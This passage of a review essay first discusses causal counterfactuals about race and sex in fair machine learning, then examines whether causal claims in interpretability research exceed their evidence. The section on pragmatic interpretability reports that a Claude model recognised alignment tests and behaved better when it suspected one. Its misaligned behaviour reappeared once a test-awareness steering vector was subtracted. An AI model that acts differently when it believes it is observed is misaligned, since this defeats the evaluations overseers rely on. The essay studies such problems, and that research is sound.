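In *Causation and Race*, Holland (2003) still gives race an important role in causal research, because the effects of other things can differ by race. For example, a researcher could ask whether a training programme helps Black and white workers equally. In *Causation and Manipulation III*, Elwert thinks Holland has a point about race and sex, but that some population scientists have taken it too far by denying that even marriage and divorce can be causes.

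Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, consider the statement "if Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan". Before anyone can judge it, they argue, someone has to say what race is. They describe three main views:

- Race is a biological trait that people inherit. One could then imagine changing it while leaving the rest of a person alone, but Kasirzadeh and Smart regard this view as scientifically outdated.
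- Races don't exist, so there is nothing to change.
- Race is a social position that history and relations of power have created. On this view, it isn't a separate trait that one could change while leaving Nora's place in society as it was.

Kasirzadeh and Smart also raise the problem of similarity. We can imagine many people who are like Nora except that they are white, some of whom grew up in another neighbourhood, went to another school or have other parents. The counterfactual may be true of some and false of others, and Kasirzadeh and Smart see no neutral way to decide who is most like her. They don't want to ban such counterfactuals, but they ask researchers to state and defend their view of race and their standard of similarity.

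Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the causal models themselves. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap vanished within departments. It arose because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. In Pearl's analysis, sex affects admission directly and also through the choice of department. He equates discrimination with the direct effect, which is the effect of changing the applicant's sex while holding the department fixed.

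This assumes that each arrow in the diagram represents a separate mechanism that one can change without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex works like this. In their view, patterns such as men choosing mathematics more often than women are part of what it means, socially, to be a man or a woman, rather than effects of a separate thing called sex. They compare this to being Catholic. Believing in the resurrection and going to Mass are part of being Catholic, so it would be odd to ask what effect being Catholic has apart from them.

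Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also compare sex with having attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but this isn't the kind of discrimination that worries people about sex, because earlobes have no social meaning. That would change if society began to steer people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. They conclude that a model that strips away everything associated with sex also strips away what makes sex discrimination wrong.

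### Replies and narrower questions

Pearl replies to Holland that something can be a cause even if we cannot change it. A structural causal model defines do(sex = male) as replacing one equation, whether or not anyone can carry out the replacement. Sean Lewis's *Non-Manipulable Causes* (2026) presents this as the main argument of a 2018 paper by Pearl. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that the philosopher Clark Glymour and others have taken a similar position.

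This is a good reply to the motto, since astronomers can discuss what would happen to the tides without a moon, but it doesn't answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. The do-operator always produces a number from a model, but they ask whether the model's variables represent things that one could change separately. If one couldn't change "sex" and "choice of department" separately, the number doesn't correspond to anything.

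Another reply comes from Kusner and colleagues, who proposed *counterfactual fairness*, a standard under which a prediction about a person should be the same as it would have been had the person belonged to another demographic group. They suggest that researchers can change one aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart respond that people don't agree on how they perceive race. Requiring such agreement seems too demanding. An experimenter can put a different name on an otherwise identical application and record what a particular group of employers does. This doesn't require a theory of race that everybody accepts, though the result applies only to that signal and those employers.

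The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) similarly argues that because researchers can't assign race at random, they have to explain how an experiment's results bear on a claim about discrimination.

The narrowest version of the question is whether a model's score changes when only an entry on the application form changes. If a bank's model has a field for sex, anyone with access to the model can change the entry and compare the scores. This test satisfies even Holland's motto, because a field is easy to manipulate. The answer is exact, but it leaves out anything that sex may have affected before the applicant filled in the form.

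Suppose that the loan applicant is a woman, that the bank's model ignores sex, and that her employer pays men $10,000 more for the same job. Changing only the sex field leaves her score at 200,000, so the bank still refuses. If her pay changes too, her income is $85,000, her savings are $28,000, and she gets the loan. Whether it is true that "had she been a man, she would have got the loan" therefore depends on whether we also change her pay. Counterfactual fairness includes the change in pay, because its formula holds a person's background variables fixed but lets income and savings respond.

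In this case, the applicant can make her complaint without supposing that she is a man. "Had my employer paid me what it pays men, the bank would have granted the loan" is about a pay policy, which the employer could change. This statement makes clear that the bank's model passes on a disadvantage that began with the employer. Whether the bank is also at fault is a moral and legal question. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that any test that changes only the recorded sex could settle it, even under conservative readings of American discrimination law.

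Supposing a different policy or perception, instead of a different identity, works less well if the disadvantage has many sources. A woman's income may depend on what her teachers encouraged her to study, which jobs she thought were open to her and who looked after the children. One can ask about each separately, but the answers may not add up to what would have happened had she been a man. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest backtracking as a possible approach to fairness, since it doesn't require cutting sex off from its causes. It would still need a measure of which alternative lives are closest to hers, and Kasirzadeh and Smart could find no neutral standard for choosing one.

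## Whether published interpretability claims exceed their evidence

Researchers were sorting explanations of machine-learning models by rung within months of *The Book of Why*. In *Machine Learning Interpretability*, Karim, Mishra and colleagues (2018) proposed three levels of interpretability: statistical, causal interventional and counterfactual. They wanted the field to organise itself around questions instead of tools, and they assigned sample questions to the levels. A statistical question is which features matter most for a classification. An interventional question is what happens to the output if we force a feature to take a new value, and a counterfactual question is how the output would have changed had a feature been absent.

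They also classed "how sensitive is the output to a feature?" as a statistical question, although one normally answers it by changing the feature. So it was already unclear whether a question was about the model or the world, an uncertainty that later affected how SHAP was classified. Their framework for answering the questions was hypothetical. An analyst would keep the features that correlate strongly with the output, look for causes among them, and then answer counterfactual questions about those causes. If the first step examines features one at a time, it can discard real causes. For example, neither input of an xor function correlates with the output by itself.

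The 2020 survey *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* repeated the three levels, called the counterfactual level the highest, and placed most traditional work on the lowest. In both papers, the levels describe the kind of question a method aims to answer. Joshi and colleagues use the ladder to grade individual claims. A claim passes if the experiment behind it is on at least as high a rung as the claim's wording implies.

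### What authors would have to state

Joshi and colleagues ask authors to state the estimand, the class of interventions (the changes to the network that the estimand involves), and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Nobody can tell the filings apart by looking at them or weighing them, but a magnet shows the difference.

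For the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small, the estimand would be the average logit difference when only the circuit's 26 heads work normally. The intervention would be Wang and colleagues' ablation of all the other heads. The equivalence class would include every other circuit that scores as well on this test. An author who stated all three would find it hard to call the 26 heads the only mechanism.

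The acceptable amount of ambiguity depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier can work with any invertible linear remixing of the true features. Steering requires separating the group of directions for one concept from those for other concepts, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating the individual features.

They also offer a one-page checklist, on which researchers write down the estimand, the rung of their method and the rung of their claim. If the claim is on a higher rung than the method, the researchers either add experiments or weaken the wording, for example from "implements" to "correlates with". They then list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, the variations they tested, and the models and tasks the result applies to.

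### A pilot study of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models, dated 2021 to 2026, to find out how often wording and evidence differ. They chose the papers to cover the main methods, not at random. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, extracted the claims from each paper and assigned each claim two rungs, one for the method and one for the wording. The gap is the wording's rung minus the method's rung, or zero if the method's rung is higher.

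Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 86 had no gap, 76 (41.1%) had a gap of one rung, and 23 (12.4%) had a gap of two. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method allowed (95% interval about 44% to 63%). When Joshi and colleagues excused 12 claims whose gap came only from a conventional verb or the word "the", the figure fell to 47.0%. The average rate of claims with a gap was highest in papers on circuit discovery (64%) and lowest in applied work (35%). Abstracts and main texts had almost the same rate, so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording.

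Joshi and colleagues had 43 claims from 12 papers checked against the original texts. Of these, 84% needed no correction, and most errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared. They also had seven language models from six companies classify all 186 claims with the same codebook. The table shows how well the models agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

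| What the models judged | Alpha | Claims on which all seven agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Rung of the method | 0.66 | 69.9% |
| Rung of the claim | 0.56 | 34.4% |
| Size of the gap | 0.56 | 41.4% |
| Confidence in the judgement | 0.11 | 5.9% |

Joshi and colleagues had set an agreement threshold of 0.6 for the two rungs in advance, and agreement on the rung of the claim fell below it. Even this level of agreement may overstate the method's reliability, because all the models were given the same worked examples and probably learned from much of the same literature.

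The choice of model made a large difference. DeepSeek V3 found a gap in 34.4% of claims and Mistral Large in 65.6%, and the average over the seven models was about 51%. Claude Opus 4.5 found a gap in 41.9% when it worked from a fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% in the original session, where it had search tools and human oversight. The 95% interval accounts only for which papers were sampled, so it leaves out this variation. Joshi and colleagues call a range of 47% to 54% robust, but the results of their own replications extend well beyond it in both directions.

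### Where "encodes" belongs

In the codebook, "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "the circuit" count as signs of a Rung 3 claim. A trained probe provides Rung 1 evidence, so concluding from it that the model encodes a property goes two rungs beyond the evidence. Claiming to have found "the circuit" for a behaviour by patching activations goes one rung beyond, because patching provides Rung 2 evidence.

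This step is hard to defend, because Joshi and colleagues put "encodes" on a different rung in each of three places. Their codebook puts it on Rung 3. Their discussion of probes treats it as a Rung 2 claim, because it requires evidence that the model uses the concept, which they say an intervention could provide. Their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association, which is Rung 1. An author could therefore train a probe, write "encodes", pass the checklist, and still have the largest possible gap between claim and evidence in the pilot study. The checklist also classifies swapping activations between runs to test an algorithm as counterfactual, while the codebook classifies it as interventional.

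A Rung 3 claim is about what would have happened in a particular case. "This layer encodes sentiment" isn't about a particular case, and "the circuit" implies that there is only one mechanism, which is a different kind of claim. Joshi and colleagues accept this elsewhere in the paper, where they write that the problem with calling a circuit "the mechanism" is a failure to rule out alternatives, not a mismatch between rungs.

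If we count all the Rung 3 wording as Rung 2, the overall rate of gaps falls from 53.5% to between 12% and 19%, because only claims with a Rung 1 method can then have a gap. The study has 36 such claims, 23 of them with two-rung gaps, so between 23 and 36 claims would still have a gap. Many of the other claims in the study may still be too strong, because they imply a uniqueness that nobody has shown, but counting rungs is a poor way to measure that.

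Joshi and colleagues defend the strict reading because they wanted to measure what a hurried reader or a policymaker might take away from a paper. For the same reason, they put hedged claims such as "may encode" on the same rung as unhedged ones. Measuring what such readers take away is reasonable, but the study used only language models following a codebook. A survey asking people what they understand by "encodes" would be a better test.

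They also warn against citing the rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. One paper they used to calibrate the annotation describes its result as a full reverse-engineering of an algorithm, which counts as a gap, yet several groups have replicated the findings. They give examples of careful wording from papers whose verbs describe what a method achieved, as in "probes fail to generalise", rather than what the network does internally.

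### An audit of stated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked at whether papers state the assumptions under which their data identify a causal effect. They take this standard from econometrics, where authors who make causal claims normally state such assumptions. Economists still argue about the assumptions, but readers can see which ones a claim depends on. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't switch on a pathway that is inactive in normal runs.

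Lin and Liu first audited ten well-known papers, with one person doing the coding. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six discussed such assumptions in part. Their objection, which they sum up as "Validation is not identification", is to treating a good score on some measure, such as how much of a model's behaviour a circuit preserves, as support for a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumes. Five of the papers did this, and three more did so with caveats.

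They then had two people code another 30 papers. Again, none had a dedicated section on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 gave a validation score instead of stating their assumptions, depending on how the coders' disagreements are resolved. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts, venues, years and the type of method. Abstracts don't show whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so finding none in this second set adds little evidence to the first result.

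Agreement between the coders, measured by Cohen's kappa (also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance), was 0.56 for the type of claim in the abstract, 0.52 for whether the paper tested its assumptions, 0.43 for substitution and 0.26 for disclosure. When another person recoded substitution and disclosure, agreement with the earlier codes was 0.25 and 0.08, respectively. Lin and Liu take the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. It could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear, or that abstracts contain too little information.

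Some of the codes are also questionable. Lin and Liu record no falsifiability test for the paper on the name-completion circuit, even though Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would expose mechanisms missing from their circuit, and reported that the circuit did badly on this test. A researcher can test an assumption thoroughly without giving it its own section. The audit does show that these ten papers didn't collect their assumptions in one place, where a reader could check them.

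Lin and Liu propose five rules for papers that use causal language:

1. State in the abstract whether the main claim is causal or an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that identifies it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one.
4. For each core assumption, report a test or a sensitivity analysis, or state what finding would count against it.
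5. Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

They consider three objections. The first is that this research is engineering, not causal science. They reply that authors who avoid causal language needn't follow the rules, but this lets an author comply by changing a verb and leaving the experiments as they are. The second objection is that formal disclosure is premature in a young field, and they answer that authors need only state what their experiments already assume. The third is that authors would fill such sections with boilerplate, and their only answer is to ask reviewers to watch for it.

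### Judging methods by results

Some researchers think the field should worry less about what its methods identify and more about what they achieve. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes how the company's interpretability team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now picks a goal that matters for safety and measures progress on a proxy task that it can test on today's models. Success on that task would be evidence of progress towards the goal.

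Sparse autoencoders were one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 improving how well autoencoders reconstructed activations, but could not tell how useful a given improvement was. They learned more by testing a concrete prediction. They expected probes built on a few autoencoder features to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but found that the probes mostly did not.

Their main example of success comes from Anthropic. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dropped to 0% on the company's alignment tests because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The rate rose to about 8%, a result that did not require a full account of the network.

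Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. In the steering example, the rise from 0% to 8% is a valid Rung 2 result whatever the vector represents. But the 8% is a good estimate of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test only if the vector removes that suspicion and little else. If the vector also made the model more careless, for instance, the 8% would be too high. Nanda and colleagues call it a "core difficulty" to distinguish a real effect of test awareness from side effects of the intervention.

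Joshi and colleagues also argue that a theory of identifiability makes failures like that of the autoencoder probes "predictable rather than surprising". But they explained this failure only after a proxy task had exposed it, and they acknowledge that they have not yet shown that their framework can predict which changes in the data will cause problems.

In practice the two sides recommend much the same experiments. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception. They advise testing on different kinds of data and accept a mechanistic claim as a proxy task if it predicts the result of an intervention. The two sides disagree about what to do when two explanations predict the same results on every task anyone cares about. A pragmatist can use either, while Joshi and colleagues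 would want the paper to mention both.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* at the Alignment Forum objected to the pragmatic approach for a different reason, arguing that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. This dispute is about which research to fund and doesn't affect how strong a claim a finished experiment can support.

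### Defining interpretability by symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, start from the model instead of the claim. A symmetry, in their sense, is a transformation that preserves some structure. They propose that a model is interpretable for a particular user if it meets four conditions:

- *Inference equivariance*: the user can predict the model's outputs. Translating an input into the user's terms and reasoning from there gives the same answer as running the model and translating its output.
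- *Information invariance*: the model works from a compressed version of the input that keeps only what matters for the task.
- *Concept-closure invariance*: the model's concepts apply to the same things as the user's, so that "red" in the model is "red" for the user.
- *Structural invariance*: the model has a form that the user can reason about.

The first condition expresses the aim, and the others make it practical. Checking every input is infeasible even for black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels. There are about 10³⁰ possible images, though this is far fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe, not more as the paper claims. The fourth condition makes interpretability depend on the user. For example, a student who can think only in weighted sums can't simulate a model that computes xor, but a researcher who can handle a function with a bend in it can.

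Barbiero and colleagues include Pearl's ladder in their framework by treating interventions and counterfactuals as two forms of a single kind of probabilistic inference. They compute counterfactuals using Pearl's steps of abduction, action and prediction. This gives a unified way to calculate answers once the model and its background variables are known, but it doesn't help determine from data which model is right.

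Joshi and colleagues argue that the framework doesn't explain how breaking a symmetry leads to the failures researchers observe. They also argue that, by favouring structure people can follow, it may lead researchers to overlook structure that affects a model's behaviour but matches no human concept.

The two proposals address different questions. Barbiero and colleagues define when a person can understand a model, whereas the ladder concerns whether an experiment supports a statement. A researcher can make a well-supported claim about an opaque network, such as that removing a certain head lowers a score, and an unsupported one about a simple model. Even with a complete definition of interpretability, researchers would still need to grade claims. Barbiero and colleagues ask researchers to state which symmetries their methods assume, so their proposal also leads to a disclosure rule.

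### Differences between experiments on the same rung

Three rungs may also be too few for grading claims. Evidence can be on the right rung and still fit several answers, as when many circuits can explain one behaviour. Joshi and colleagues call this an "identification gap", and a grade based on rungs alone would miss it.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, took up the calls from both Joshi's group and Lin and Liu in November, and worked out what patching can distinguish. Usually, researchers patch one component at a time. Suppose that component A feeds component B, that B normally copies A's value, and that both are 0 in the original run. Here are two candidate accounts of how the output y depends on their values a and b:

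| Experiment | a | b | y = b | y = b + a(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 and let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 1 and hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The extra term is zero whenever b equals a or a is 0, and patching one component at a time produces only those cases. No number of such experiments can distinguish the two accounts, but a single experiment that controls both components can. Both kinds of experiment are on Rung 2.

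Patching one component at a time misses more as the number of components grows. For linear connections and candidate accounts that are polynomials of degree three or less, Kadu and colleagues prove that this method misses 30% of the dimensions along which accounts can differ when there are two components, and 71% when there are five. Real networks don't fit these assumptions as neatly, and in 185 runs on three language models, the method always picked up at least some of such a difference. But in 171 of those runs, the mean-square signal from the interaction being tested was more than ten times as large when both components were patched together.

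Kadu and colleagues then tested whether an interaction of this kind matters in the name-completion circuit. They changed one of the heads that turn the name movers away from the repeated name, and measured whether a name mover's output still had the same effect on the answer. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.6% of its typical size, though the largest change within a run was typically 17%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts also found small changes. They still call the result exploratory because a comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive. For this circuit, the usual assumption that a head's effect stays the same when another head changes was nearly right, although the usual experiments could not have shown this.

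A paper can match its wording to its rung and still be wrong because its measurements are faulty. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six faults that produce a plausible number instead of an error. In some architectures, for example, a standard calculation overstates an attention head's contribution threefold. In another example, the effect of a patch switches sign erratically because the outcome is already at its maximum. The evidence comes from four models in one research programme, and each fault appeared in only one or two of them.

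Kadu and colleagues therefore suggest more technical reporting rules. Before looking at the outputs, authors should decide which mechanisms they are considering. They should also record the internal states their experiments reach and test their account on combinations of changes they didn't use to build it. These rules would catch the problem in the table above, which a statement of rungs or a general list of assumptions might not reveal.

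In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) worry that passing a checklist may give "a false sense of rigor". They want minimal guidelines that researchers can keep revising, and a public platform for the replications, negative results and criticisms that don't fit into papers. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. It took a third study to find that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made their results impossible to compare.
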